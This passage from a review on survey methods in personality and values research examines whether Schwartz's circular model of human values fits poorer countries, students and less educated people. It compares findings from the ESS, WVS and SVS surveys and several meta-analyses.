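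Differences between interviewers accounted for 5.3% of the variation in answers on average and up to 25% in some regions. When the researchers assigned interviewers at random, the figure was 9% in Kenya and 3% in Colombia, so the effect did not come only from which interviewer visited which village. In an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school, about 40% answered aloud to an interviewer and the rest answered on paper. The paper answers were better on every measure of quality, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the paper answers were still worse than those from the website.

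In the survey data, some of the five traits were more distinct than others. Emotional stability remained fairly distinct in most countries, while items for conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness often grouped with items for other traits. Laajaj and colleagues suggest that respondents' wish to look good may affect conscientiousness and agreeableness most. Bad measurement can distort one dimension and leave another largely intact, so it could still explain why the growth–protection axis is weak even though the social–person axis holds up.

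The parallel is far from exact, because the circle also fits poorly outside household surveys. Schwartz and Cieciuch's data came mainly from convenience samples, and Ghana and the Philippines had two of the three worst results on the growth–protection dimension. On the personality website, Ghana's congruence was .97 and that of the Philippines was .85. The people in the two studies were different, but Ghana's website result at least makes it doubtful that educated Ghanaians generally have trouble with questionnaires in English.

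*The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* treats the weaker fit of Schwartz's model in less developed societies as another example of a general weakness of psychological questionnaires. That may be right, but a general weakness does not predict that self-transcendence and openness will correlate less positively in poorer countries, as they do even before centring.

Whether people answer aloud or in private could still contribute to the differences within Europe. In the first ESS round, 66% of respondents answered the value questions aloud to an interviewer, while almost everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half the respondents in Norway, returned them by post. Private answers were therefore most common in some of the richest countries. But a country can have a strong growth–protection axis without them, since Austria had the strongest one that year and did not rely on the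 post. The ESS recently switched to self-completion, but this will not isolate the effect either, because the survey changed the wording of the items at the same time.

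## Whether the misfit follows the people sampled or the survey used

Studies of students have mostly used the SVS, while studies of general populations have mostly used the short portraits in the ESS and WVS, often in different countries. So when the circle fits students in one country but fails in a household survey in another, the difference may come from the people, the questionnaire, the country or some combination of these.

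Two papers in the same 2012 issue of the journal *Survey Research Methods* help to separate the effect of the people sampled from the effect of the survey used. One compared what students' values predict with what other people's values predict. The other grouped 318 sets of correlations between values by similarity, then examined which kinds of samples were grouped together.

### Values and trust in institutions

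In 2002, Thierry Devos, Dario Spini and Schwartz argued that the links between values and trust in institutions should rise and fall in a wave around the circle, because institutions preserve order and tradition and limit personal freedom. Trust should be most positively related to security and most negatively related to self-direction, on the far side of the circle.

Morselli, Spini and Devos (2012), in *Human Values and Trust in Institutions across Countries*, tested whether these relations are the same in every country. In simplified form, their model of the trust of person $i$ in country $j$ is

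$$T_{ij} = \alpha_j + \sum_k (\beta_k + u_{kj})\,v_{kij} + e_{ij},$$

where $v_{kij}$ is the person's rating of value $k$, $\beta_k$ is the average slope linking that value to trust, and $u_{kj}$ is the country's departure from the average slope. If a value predicts trust equally well everywhere, the variance of $u_{kj}$ is zero. The model also controlled for each person's average rating.

They fitted the model to four datasets. Three measured confidence in the political system, the courts and the police. The fourth, Spini's, recorded whether students thought their government was doing enough to protect human rights. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and observed order of the ten slopes.

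| Data | People | Countries | Values measured with | Slopes that varied between countries | Match to the predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's students and teachers, 1996 | 4,757 | 17 | SVS | 0 of 10 | .84 |
| Spini's students, 1996 | 3,838 | 21 | SVS | 1 of 10 | .82 |
| WVS students, 2005 wave | 3,031 | 36 | ten WVS items | 2 of 10 | .31 |
| WVS non-students, 2005 wave | 29,279 | 43 | ten WVS items | 6 of 10 | .34 |

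Morselli and colleagues tested whether values relate to trust in the same way across countries. They accepted that this was so in the three sets of mainly student data, where 27 of the 30 slopes did not vary significantly. They rejected it for non-students, where the slopes varied for power, hedonism, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity.

The variances among non-students are only .001 or .002, but the slopes are small too. For power, the average slope was .018, and a variance of .002 implies a standard deviation of about .045. If the slopes are normally distributed, people who value power more would be less trusting in about a third of countries, even though the average relation is positive. The direction of the relation is more consistent for tradition, which had an average slope of .032 and a standard deviation of about .032, so the relation would be negative in roughly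 one country in six.

National conditions explained little of this variation. Morselli and colleagues used an index of social progress, which combines 45 social, political and economic indicators, and an index of governance quality. Valuing power was more positively associated with trust in countries with less social progress, and adjusting for this reduced the variance in power's slope from .002 to .001. Social progress also had a marginal effect on the slope for benevolence, and governance on the slope for universalism, but neither slope's variance changed at three decimal places. All six slopes still varied significantly after these adjustments, but among WVS students, the two slopes that had differed no longer varied significantly.

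### The difference in sample size

The WVS comparison is the more useful half of the study because both groups answered the same questionnaire. But it had only about 84 students per country, compared with about 680 non-students. A slope's uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a country's slope should be nearly three times as uncertain for students as for non-students. The standard errors of the average slopes differ by a similar factor, at .012 to .021 for students and .005 to .008 for non-students. Some student samples were very small, with 23 people in Vietnam and 27 each in Bulgaria and Romania.

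A variance of .001 could easily go undetected in such data. Only two variances reached significance among WVS students, .005 for tradition and .007 for stimulation, and both were larger than any among non-students. Only tradition's slope varied significantly in both groups, and its estimated variance was five times as large among students. The results are therefore not good evidence that students' slopes are more alike across countries than non-students' slopes. To find out, researchers could repeatedly draw 84 non-students at random from each country, refit the model and count how many slopes still vary significantly.

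Schwartz's 1996 data are better evidence for equivalence because they cover about 280 people per country and show no significant variation between countries. However, 17 countries is a small number for estimating how much countries differ, and most of them were fairly rich.

Morselli and colleagues nevertheless favour the explanation that students really do differ from the rest of the population. They cite their earlier comparison, in which the ten WVS items gave slopes similar in size and sign to those from the 21 ESS items. They also found no effect of whether a country had a proper population sample, but the coefficient they report is for the country's average level of trust, so it does not show whether poor sampling made the slopes differ.

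### A wave that changes with the survey

The order of the slopes, by contrast, matched the prediction well in both SVS datasets and poorly in both WVS datasets. Within the WVS, it made almost no difference whether the respondents were students. Security, which should have had the strongest link with trust, had almost none in either WVS group.

This study of trust is also relevant to the growth–protection axis. The predicted wave gives positive slopes to security, conformity, power, tradition and achievement, and negative ones to self-direction, universalism, stimulation, benevolence and hedonism. Rudnev and colleagues group the first five as protection values and the other five as growth values. The average slopes that Morselli and colleagues report can therefore show which axis trust follows. For each axis, the table gives the difference in average slope between its two groups of values.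 The answer scales differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Data | Protection minus growth | Social minus person |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's students and teachers | .035 | .013 |
| Spini's students | .146 | .076 |
| WVS students | .008 | .029 |
| WVS non-students | .012 | .017 |

In the SVS data, trust depends mainly on whether people favour protection or growth. In the WVS data, it depends more on whether they favour social or personal goals, and this is even clearer among students than among non-students. The slopes are uncertain, especially for WVS students, so their exact sizes are unreliable. But WVS students do not resemble the students who answered the SVS, as they should if the growth–protection contrast were weak only outside universities.

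The countries changed along with the questionnaire. The WVS data include Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Zambia, where a weaker growth–protection axis could produce the same result. Spini's student samples make this less likely to be the full explanation, because they included Uganda, Senegal, Ivory Coast and India, and their slopes still followed the wave. The questionnaire is a plausible cause because the SVS scores averaged at least three items per value, while the WVS has one. Morselli and colleagues suggest that poorer measurement may explain why the predicted order did not hold in the WVS.

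Trust is also only an indirect test of the circle, because the police may protect people in one country but extort money from them in another. Morselli and colleagues acknowledge that the circle needs a more direct test.

### Eight clusters of samples

Steinmetz and colleagues tested the circle directly, using 318 correlation matrices from 88 studies and the ESS that covered 251,239 people in 65 countries. Each matrix contains the 45 correlations among the ten values in one sample. Few published articles print such a matrix, so the researchers wrote to 230 authors, and 60 sent matrices or raw data. The collection is heavily European, with 59 matrices each from Eastern Europe and Latin Europe, eight from sub-Saharan Africa and six from southern Asia.

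They sorted the matrices into eight clusters using only the similarity of the correlations, not region, questionnaire or type of sample. If one of these three dominates a cluster, it is therefore probably related to that cluster's pattern. They then fitted Browne's circumplex model to each cluster. In the table, "students" includes adolescents, and the last column gives the researchers' judgment of whether the values appeared where the theory places them.

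| Cluster | Matrices | Main regions | From the ESS | Students | Using the PVQ | RMSEA | Match to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Nordic 42% | 0% | 61% | 58% | not available | good |
| B | 43 | Eastern Europe 79% | 95% | 0% | 100% | .080 | very bad |
| C | 36 | mixed | 17% | 47% | 53% | .092 | very bad |
| D | 47 | Latin Europe 21%, German-speaking 21%, Latin America 17% | 4% | 70% | 85% | .046 | very good |
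| E | 35 | Eastern Europe 26%, Latin Europe 26%, German-speaking 23% | 0% | 37% | 79% | .094 | good |
| F | 50 | German-speaking 36%, Nordic 34% | 82% | 4% | 100% | .057 | good |
| G | 54 | Latin Europe 30%, English-speaking 24% | 7% | 50% | 75% | .000 | good |
| H | 17 | English-speaking 29%, Latin America 24%, German-speaking 18% | 6% | 65% | 40% | .038 | bad |

Clusters B and C fail in nearly the same way. Openness and self-enhancement values group together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other. This is the flattened circle that a weak growth–protection axis produces. Both clusters also clearly fail on both criteria, since each has an RMSEA above the limit of .06.

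The comparison between clusters B and F is the most informative one in the study. Both consist almost entirely of non-students who answered the PVQ, mostly in the ESS, and together they contain nearly two thirds of all respondents. In the German-speaking and Nordic countries of cluster F, the values fell in the expected order except for self-direction, which lay very close to its neighbours but on the wrong side of stimulation. The gaps between universalism and stimulation and between power and security were also wider than expected. These are the two links that close the circle, so even in F it is slightly flattened. But the order mostly held in F, so neither the PVQ nor a general-population sample is enough to explain why the circle failed in B. The cause must be something about the countries in B or how the survey worked there.

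At one point the paper describes cluster B as consisting almost entirely of Eastern European studies from outside the ESS. This contradicts its table and its label for the cluster, as 95% of the matrices come from the ESS. The error matters because it would attribute the misfit to a collection of smaller studies rather than to a carefully standardised survey.

### Results that complicate the pattern

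Data from Eastern Europe do not always produce the flattened circle. About a quarter of cluster E also came from Eastern Europe, and that cluster had only one value out of place, with security between tradition and benevolence. None of the data in cluster E came from the ESS. Steinmetz and colleagues concluded that the region alone does not explain the failure in B. The failure may depend on the combination of region and survey.

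That suspicion is reasonable, but cluster E is weak support for it. A quarter of its 35 matrices is about nine, so its circle rests mostly on data from elsewhere. Its RMSEA of .094 is also worse than B's, so it fits better only in that more of its values are in the right order. Its matrices were much less alike than B's, so the average correlations describe any single matrix less well. And 37% of its samples were students, so the people sampled may have changed along with the survey. A fairer comparison would give the same questionnaire to the general public of one Eastern European country in two differently run surveys.

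The mixed cluster C contains seven of the eight sub-Saharan matrices, far more than chance would produce, since only about one matrix in nine belongs to this cluster. However, four of the African matrices come from Cameroon, so they are not independent evidence about the continent. African matrices are also a minority of the cluster, and almost every region supplied between 6% and 19% of its matrices. Whatever flattened the circle in C therefore also affected some samples from much richer places. Nearly half the matrices in C came from the SVS, and Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that using this survey makes the circle less likely to appear.

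Results from other poorer regions are less consistent. Asian matrices fell into clusters A, C and H, one of which fitted the theory well. The region the researchers call Arabic includes Turkey, and 4 of its 11 matrices were in cluster D, which matched the theory best. Most of the region's matrices are Turkish, so the very weak axis found in Turkey's ESS data may not appear in every Turkish sample.

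Clusters D and H show that the share of students alone predicts little about how well the values follow the circle's order. Students make up 70% of D and 65% of H, yet D has the best order of any cluster and H has one of the worst. All ten values in H fell in one half of the circle, which suggests acquiescence rather than the flattening seen in B and C. H also had the largest share of SVS studies.

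### What being a student changes

A separate analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of student status. They estimated how each of the 45 correlations changed with student status, the questionnaire, whether the data came from the ESS, and whether the study had been published. On average, correlations were .08 lower in student samples. The researchers had expected a more diverse structure to appear at later ages.

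The average change in the correlations matters less than how much the changes vary, because student status affects the circle only if it changes some correlations more than others. If it lowered every correlation by the same amount, the order of the values would stay the same.

| Feature of the sample | Average change in correlations | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Students instead of non-students | −.08 | −.15 to .04 |
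| SVS instead of PVQ | .05 | −.20 to .30 |
| ESS instead of other studies | .04 | −.16 to .22 |
| Unpublished instead of published | .00 | −.19 to .17 |

Of the four features, student status has the narrowest range, less than half that of the questionnaire. It mainly shifts the general level of the correlations, while switching between the SVS and the PVQ changes their pattern. The level may be lower for students because they agree less readily with everything, which would fit earlier findings on acquiescence and education. However, the reported results for these features do not separate out the country, so some of each effect could come from where the studies took place.

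Centring could also have produced part of the student effect. In cluster A, where 61% of the samples were students, 27 of the 45 average correlations were negative, and the program could not invert the matrix to compute the usual measures of fit. Centred scores cause this problem because they sum to zero, so some of the studies in A had probably supplied centred data. The researchers did not record which studies had centred their ratings. If student studies did so more often, their correlations would be lower whatever the students were like.

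Comparisons within the SVS do not consistently show students fitting best either. In Fontaine and colleagues' data, students came closer to the average structure than teachers did. But in 73 student and 60 teacher samples, Rudnev and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between self-transcendence and conservation among teachers and no significant correlation among students. The correlation was positive in the ESS and WVS, as it is when the social–person axis dominates, so by this measure teachers were furthest from the flattened pattern. The difference between these two groups and the general population is hard to interpret because the general-population surveys also used a different questionnaire.

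Another common assumption is that students are a uniform group, so their values would vary less from country to country. Morselli and colleagues raised this as a possible reason for their result. Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, tested the assumption with 6,352 students and 78,385 non-students from 59 countries in the sixth wave of the WVS. They compared 12 personality traits and attitudes, including confidence in political institutions, but not Schwartz's ten values.

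Students did not vary significantly less than other people on any of the 12 measures, either within countries or between them. For confidence in political institutions, the standard deviation of the country medians was .40 among students and .41 among other people. Students also differed from the public in no consistent direction. They were less conscientious than other people in Brazil, China and Germany but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. Student samples can therefore badly distort a comparison between countries. Chinese students were more open to new experiences than Pakistani students by 1.38 standard deviations, but in the general public the difference was only .15.

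These results concern the level and spread of single traits, so they could hold even if students and everyone else organised their values in the same way. But they weaken the idea that the circle fits students because students everywhere are alike. Hanel and Vione could not tell whether age or education explained the differences they found, because the students were about half the age of the other respondents and better educated.

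Education can be studied separately within one country. Steinmetz, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Testing measurement invariance using multigroup CFA*, used a 28-item version of the PVQ in a telephone survey of 1,677 Germans aged 16 to 60. They compared people who had finished the lower, intermediate or highest level of secondary school. The items reflected the values equally strongly in all three groups, although the researchers had expected less educated people to give more random answers, which would weaken the link between the items and the values. Only five of the 45 correlations between values differed significantly between the groups, by amounts the researchers considered small.

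Less schooling therefore did not noticeably distort the structure of values in Germany, even though less educated people gave more importance to security, tradition and conformity. But even the least educated group had completed lower secondary school. Among the WVS non-students Morselli and colleagues analysed, 6% had no formal education and another 22% had attended only primary school. None of the comparisons here is between students and people with so little schooling who answered the same full-length questionnaire in the same poor country.

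## Whether national wealth or schooling explains the difference

Researchers who say that poorer or less educated people do not fit the circle may mean countries or individuals. The two claims differ because income and schooling vary among people within both poor and rich countries. Researchers may also be predicting that the circle will widen as a poor country grows richer. The best evidence is about national income, and most of it comes from one large analysis.

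### Ten surveys in 104 countries

Rudnev and colleagues analyzed 376 samples totaling 466,047 respondents. Of these samples, 152 came from six ESS rounds, 104 from two WVS waves, and 120 from the SVS (54 of teachers and 66 of students). They calculated the six correlations among the four higher-order values within each sample, then combined the results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true correlation differs between samples and estimates its average.

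| Pair of higher-order values | Place on the circle | Average correlation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | opposite | −.73 | −.86 to −.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | opposite | −.56 | −.76 to −.26 |
| Self-transcendence and openness to change | neighbours (growth) | −.41 | −.72 to .08, both pairs together |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | neighbours (protection) | −.41 | as above |
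| Self-transcendence and conservation | neighbours (social) | .08 | −.45 to .55 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | neighbours (person) | .09 | −.36 to .60 |

Opposite values correlated negatively in every sample. The two growth values also correlated negatively in 375 of the 376 samples, as did the two protection values, although the theory places the values in each pair next to each other. Centring the scores would by itself produce correlations of about −.33, so the difference in correlation between these pairs and the other neighbouring pairs is more informative than the negative sign.

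The circle can keep its order despite this gap. The order requires each value to correlate more highly with both of its neighbours than with its opposite, and on average each one does. Self-transcendence, for instance, correlates at .08 and −.41 with its neighbours, conservation and openness, and at −.56 with its opposite, self-enhancement. As in the earlier invented example, a shorter growth–protection axis makes the spacing more uneven but doesn't change the order as long as the axis has some length.

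In some surveys the sequence barely holds. The table compares two pairs of neighbours with the opposite pair they must exceed.

| Survey | Self-transcendence and openness | Conservation and self-enhancement | Self-transcendence and self-enhancement (opposites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS, average of six rounds | −.40 | −.44 | −.57 |
| SVS teachers | −.36 | −.33 | −.60 |
| SVS students | −.40 | −.33 | −.67 |
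| WVS, fifth wave | −.44 | −.46 | −.48 |
| WVS, sixth wave | −.44 | −.46 | −.45 |

In the sixth WVS wave, self-enhancement is no closer to conservation, its neighbour on the circle, than to self-transcendence, its opposite. The WVS covers many poorer countries, which could explain this result, but random error in its two-item scales also makes opposite values look less opposed. These figures therefore cannot separate the effect of the countries from that of the questionnaire.

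### What changes with national income

Rudnev and colleagues measured wealth as the logarithm of gross national income per person, adjusted for prices. They also tested average years of schooling and the Gini index of income inequality. The table shows how much each correlation changes when income or schooling rises by one standard deviation.

| Pair | Income alone | Income, schooling held constant | Income, schooling and inequality held constant | Schooling, income held constant |
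|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence and openness | .09 | .11 | .15 | −.03 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | .05 | .08 | .08 | −.04 |
| Self-transcendence and conservation | −.09 | −.12 | −.17 | .04 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | −.01 | −.06 | −.07 | .06 |
| Openness and conservation | −.01 | .00 | .01 | −.02 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.02 | −.01 | .00 | −.02 |

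These coefficients appear to be in units of the correlation itself, although Rudnev and colleagues call them standardised. A fully standardised coefficient of .09 would explain less than 1% of the differences between samples, whereas income alone explained up to 40%. Schooling explained at most 13% and inequality less than 9%.

The first column implies that the correlation between self-transcendence and openness is about −.50 in a country one standard deviation below average income and about −.32 in a country one standard deviation above it. The six correlations together also give a rough estimate of the length of each axis. If the four values have equal variance, the variance of the growth–protection contrast is proportional to

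$$4 + 2\,(r_{TO} + r_{CE} - r_{TC} - r_{TE} - r_{OC} - r_{OE}),$$

where $T$ is self-transcendence, $O$ openness, $C$ conservation and $E$ self-enhancement. Exchanging $r_{TO}$ and $r_{CE}$ with $r_{TC}$ and $r_{OE}$ gives the social–person contrast.

| Country | Growth–protection variance as a share of social–person variance | Length of the shorter axis relative to the longer |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation poorer than average | .45 | 67% |
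| Average | .54 | 73% |
| One standard deviation richer than average | .63 | 79% |

The average is close to the .56 that Strack and Dobewall's variances imply for Europe, even though they used a different method. Random error adds to both axes, so the true ratios are probably lower. But the circle tends to be moderately flatter in poorer countries than in richer ones. Turkey, where Strack and Dobewall found that one axis almost completely disappeared, is an extreme case.

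The order of the values is less certain at the bottom of the income range. One standard deviation below the average, self-transcendence is still slightly closer to openness (−.50) than to self-enhancement (−.54). If the trend continued for another standard deviation, the figures would be −.59 and −.52, putting self-transcendence closer to self-enhancement and breaking the expected order. This extrapolation suggests that the very poorest countries may differ in the order of their values as well as the spacing.

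Without controls, opposite values were slightly more strongly opposed in richer countries, and with controls the opposition did not depend on income. The researchers had predicted weaker opposition in richer countries because they thought all four values would become more independent. The results make sense if development only lengthens the growth–protection axis. In the earlier invented example, opposite values correlate at −1 however short that axis is.

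Some of the four results for neighbouring values are more reliable than others. Income was almost unrelated to the correlation between openness and self-enhancement until the researchers controlled for schooling. The larger coefficients with inequality held constant are hard to interpret because that model excluded the 165 of 376 samples without inequality data. The relation between income and the two growth values is more reliable. It appears in every version of the model, and separate analyses of each survey largely confirmed the results.

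The flattening may also explain why the link between valuing self-transcendence and favouring immigration is weaker in poorer countries, as a 2008 study cited by Rudnev and colleagues found. The study controlled for conservation but not openness. In poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence tend to score low on openness. If openness also makes people more favourable to immigrants, leaving it out would hide part of the effect of self-transcendence. The weaker link would then not mean that concern for others matters less in those countries.

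The data support the claim that the growth–protection axis is shorter in poorer countries, but they do not show that higher income lengthens it. Income is related to political history, religion, urban life and many other factors that Rudnev and colleagues did not include in their models.

### More schooling, simpler structure

Contrary to what the researchers expected, among countries with the same income, those with more years of schooling had a simpler value structure, dominated more by the contrast between social and personal focus. In these countries, the two growth values were more negatively correlated with each other, as were the two protection values.

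This does not mean that countries with more schooling generally have simpler structures. Schooling and income go together, with correlations between .26 and .63 depending on the year. When two standardised predictors correlate at $r$, the relation of schooling on its own is roughly

$$b_{\text{alone}} = b_{\text{schooling}} + r\,b_{\text{income}}.$$

With $r$ at .6, near the top of the range, the coefficient for self-transcendence and openness becomes $-.03 + .6 \times .11 \approx .04$. Countries with more schooling would then have a slightly less negative correlation between the two growth values. With $r$ at .26, the coefficient is about zero. The reversal appears only after controlling for income.

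Rudnev and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is confounding: the model may not have separated schooling from income properly. The correlation of .63 between schooling and income would not normally make them impossible to separate, but schooling could still stand in for something the model omits. Communist rule is a plausible candidate, since many formerly communist countries have more years of schooling than their income would predict. Ukraine has a much lower income than Turkey but more years of schooling, and its growth–protection axis is among the weakest in Europe. If communist rule or its collapse weakened the axis there, the model could attribute part of that effect to schooling.

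Their other explanation is that schooling really does simplify values. Lessons in moral reasoning, teachers' example, and the unwritten rules of school life may teach children to weigh their own wishes against their duties to others. Mass schooling also standardises what children learn, so a whole population might come to sort its values mainly into social and personal ones.

If schooling explains the difference, the people with the most schooling should have the simplest structure. The slightly negative correlation between self-transcendence and conservation among teachers is evidence against this, although the teachers answered a different questionnaire from the general population. Testing the explanation also requires evidence about individuals, which average years of schooling do not provide.

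### Why national averages say little about individuals

A correlation in a whole country can differ from the correlation at every level of schooling within it. Suppose half the people in a country have a secondary education and half do not. Within each half, openness and conservation are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The educated half scores one point higher on openness and one point lower on conservation, a difference in the direction that surveys usually find. In the whole population, the difference between the halves adds −.25 to the covariance and .25 to each variance, so the correlation is

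$$\frac{-.25}{1.25} = -.20.$$

If everyone then completed secondary school, the correlation would become zero, although schooling would have changed only the mix of people in the country, not anyone's value structure. A country's average schooling therefore cannot show whether its less educated citizens organise their values differently, nor can its average income show whether its poor citizens do.

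The most direct comparison of education groups is the German telephone survey by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which only five of the 45 correlations between values differed across groups. The growth values self-direction and universalism correlated at .35 in all three groups, and the protection values power and security at .08, so neither of the two links that close the circle depended on schooling. Three of the five differences involved conformity, but they followed no consistent pattern. For example, power and conformity correlated at .18 in the least educated group, .35 in the middle group and .12 in the most educated.

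However, the least educated group had only 277 people. Its correlation would have to differ from that of the 606 most educated people by about .14 to stand out clearly from chance. A one-standard-deviation difference in national income goes with a change of only about .09 in the correlation between the two growth values, and a difference of that size between German education groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The survey is evidence against a large effect of schooling in a rich country where everyone compared had finished lower secondary school.

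### The same country, different living conditions

The survey of Brazilian physicians by Fischer and colleagues held education nearly constant while living conditions varied. The stability of the physicians' value structure still depended strongly on local development. Neither lack of schooling nor difficulty reading a questionnaire can explain this.

The result suggests that the surrounding society matters as well as the individual. A physician in a poor state may be well paid but still see more untreated illness and work with worse public services. But different kinds of doctors may choose to work in different states, and a survey at one point in time cannot rule this out.

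Data from physicians reveal little about people with hardly any schooling. Teixeira, Sambiase and colleagues (2014), in *Peculiaridades da Estrutura de Valores Básicos dos Brasileiros*, gave the PVQ-21 to a representative sample of 3,774 Brazilians in face-to-face interviews. About 31% had not finished lower secondary school, including 221 people who could not read or write. About half earned no more than twice the minimum wage. The circle might be expected to fail in a sample like this.

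The values nevertheless formed nine separate regions in roughly the predicted order, with hedonism and stimulation sharing one. The table shows this result alongside those of earlier Brazilian studies that Teixeira and colleagues review.

| Brazilian sample | Questionnaire | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1993 study | SVS | 9 |
| Teachers, 1993 study | SVS | 8 |
| 614 school and university students | PVQ-40 | 7 |
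| 217 university students | PVQ-40 | 8 |
| 217 university students | PVQ-21 | 8 |
| 554 industrial workers in the south | PVQ-21 | 9 |
| Representative national sample | PVQ-21 | 9 |

In Brazil, the circle fit factory workers and the general population at least as well as it fit students and teachers. The national survey had an advantage because large samples make values easier to separate, but the factory-worker sample was smaller than one of the student samples, and its values still formed more regions. The Brazilian results show no sign that the circle's order appears only among educated people.

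Teixeira and colleagues went further and concluded that the Brazilian structure tends towards that of developed societies, but the coordinates of their own map are more mixed. The squared positions of the 21 items add up to 6.50 on the social–person axis but only 3.35 on the growth–protection axis, although the two totals are nearly equal in the theoretical map from which the program started. The growth–protection axis is therefore about 72% as long as the other. Only the power and conformity items lie well towards protection. The security and achievement items should too, but they lie close to the middle of that axis, with one security item slightly on the growth side.

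The map also has weaknesses as evidence for the order. Like Bilsky and Janik's maps, it began with every item in its theoretical place. Moving the stray security item next to the other one raised Stress only from .124 to .133, so the data did little to determine where it belonged. Answers to items measuring the same value agreed poorly, with reliabilities from .23 for power to .61 for achievement. Teixeira and colleagues used the word "tends" because some opposing values did not correlate negatively.

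The study did not map the 221 people who could not read separately from the graduates, or the poorest respondents separately from the richest. Its sample shows that a population with many poor and little-schooled people can have a recognisable but flattened circle, not that those people have the same structure as everyone else. This evidence does not directly support the claim that poor or unschooled individuals fit worse than their better-off compatriots, but none of these studies has ruled it out in a poor country.

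### Whether the circle widens as countries grow richer

*Human Values and Modernization* (Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina, 2019) gives reason to doubt that all countries follow a similar path. People often assume this when they use comparisons between rich and poor countries to infer how a single country changes over time. The study combined data from the WVS and the European Values Study, a similar survey, and correlated countries' average values.

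| Countries | Correlation between average openness and average self-enhancement |
|---|---|
| Europe | −.56 |
| Europe and its former settlement colonies in the Americas and Oceania | −.35 |
| Asia and Africa | .65 |
| Asia and North Africa, without the most westernised Asian countries | .77 |

In Europe, more modernised countries gave more importance to openness and less to self-enhancement, the pursuit of success and power. In Asia and North Africa, more modernised countries gave more importance to both. Openness therefore rises with concern for others in Europe, but with self-enhancement in Asia and North Africa.

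These national averages show that growing richer may not move every population's values in the same direction. They do not show how individuals' values relate to one another. Openness and self-enhancement are negatively correlated across European national averages, but among individuals they were positively correlated in 14 of the 29 countries in the ESS round that Rudnev and colleagues examined most closely.

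Korotayev and colleagues consider two possible explanations. One is that self-enhancement rises and then falls as countries develop, and that Asian and North African countries are at an earlier stage. Japan and Taiwan support this, since both are highly developed and place as little importance on self-enhancement as Western Europe does. The other is that the regions have lastingly different cultures. Korotayev and colleagues find the cultural explanation more plausible, and report that the younger populations of Asia and Africa account for little of the difference. But they also compare different countries, and only following the same countries for long enough could show whether the rest of Asia will come to place as little importance on self-enhancement as Japan does.

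According to *Value Systems in Transformation* (2014), a conference abstract, there were practically no studies of how the relations between values change over time. *The structural organization of human values* reports that the circular structure held within countries across the first three rounds of the European Social Survey, but these cover only four years.

The early ESS rounds do not suggest that economic growth soon lengthens the growth–protection axis. In Strack and Dobewall's data, development rose slightly from 2002 to 2008, with a correlation of .18 between survey round and their development index, while the variance of the axis fell slightly, with a correlation of −.23. Romania had been above their 5% line in 2006 and Slovakia had been above it earlier, but both were below it in 2008, even though their economies had been growing fast.

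Changes within countries may explain little of the decline. The ESS covered a different set of countries in each round, and the variance estimates are so noisy that Hungary crossed the 5% line twice in six years. The same problem affects Rudnev and colleagues' results, in which the average correlation between self-transcendence and openness went from −.32 in the first round to −.42 in the sixth while the number of countries rose from 20 to 29.

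Even a reliable finding of no change over six years would not rule out an effect of national wealth. If people form their values mainly when they are young, the structure of a country's values would change as generations replace one another, long after its income had risen.

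## Whether the circle describes populations, individuals or the meaning of words

A country's circle might widen as one generation replaces another because younger people organise their values differently from their parents, or because the mix of people has changed while each person's values are organised as before. Correlations across a population cannot distinguish between these explanations, and almost all the evidence about less developed countries comes from such correlations.

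A "universal structure" of values can mean three things:

- **Across people:** those who prize a value more than others do also tend to prize its neighbours on the circle, and to care less about its opposite.
- **Within a person:** one person's priorities peak somewhere on the circle and fall away smoothly to a low point on the far side.
- **In meaning:** people judge neighbouring values to be more alike than distant ones.

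The circle can describe populations, individuals or the meaning of words without describing all three. For example, family doctors need both ambition and concern for patients, so achievement and benevolence might correlate positively in a sample of doctors, even though the same doctors could think that success and kindness mean very different things. Schwartz's argument for the circle is mainly about individuals, who find it hard to pursue conflicting goals at once, but most of his evidence is about differences between people.

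### Perfect individuals in a population with one axis

Suppose the ten values are equally spaced around the circle and everyone's centred ratings follow a cosine wave, so a person whose priorities peak at angle $\varphi$ gives the value at angle $\theta$ a score of $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$. Suppose also that half the population peaks at tradition and the other half at hedonism, directly opposite.

| Value | People who peak at tradition | People who peak at hedonism |
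|---|---|---|
| Universalism | .31 | −.31 |
| Benevolence | .81 | −.81 |
| Tradition | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Conformity | .81 | −.81 |
| Security | .31 | −.31 |
| Power | −.31 | .31 |
| Achievement | −.81 | .81 |
| Hedonism | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stimulation | −.81 | .81 |
| Self-direction | −.31 | .31 |

Every individual fits the circle perfectly. But each value has only two scores in the population, so every pair of values correlates at either 1 or −1. The five social values correlate at 1 with one another, and so do the five personal ones. Universalism and self-direction correlate at −1 even though they are neighbours on the circle, and so do security and power, which are also neighbours. The population has a social–personal axis but no growth–protection axis, because people do not differ in how much they favour growth over protection. They could still all favour growth, since a preference that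 everyone shares does not affect the correlations.

Averages can also fail to describe individuals. In this population, the average score on every value is zero, but nobody has that profile. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) similarly objects to describing a culture by its average member, and proposes counting how many people have each kind of profile instead.

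### Testing one person at a time

Gollan and Witte (2014), in *From the Interindividual to the Intraindividual Level*, tested whether the circle describes individuals. They drew up ten ideal profiles, each peaking at a different value, and correlated the rank order of each person's values with every profile. They used the highest correlation as the measure of how well that person fitted the circle and treated anything below .50 as a poor fit.

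Rudnev and colleagues report that the circle fitted more than 70% of European respondents quite well on this test, but fitted less well in Southern and Eastern Europe. This is the most direct sign that the misfit in less developed countries might also exist within individuals' own values.

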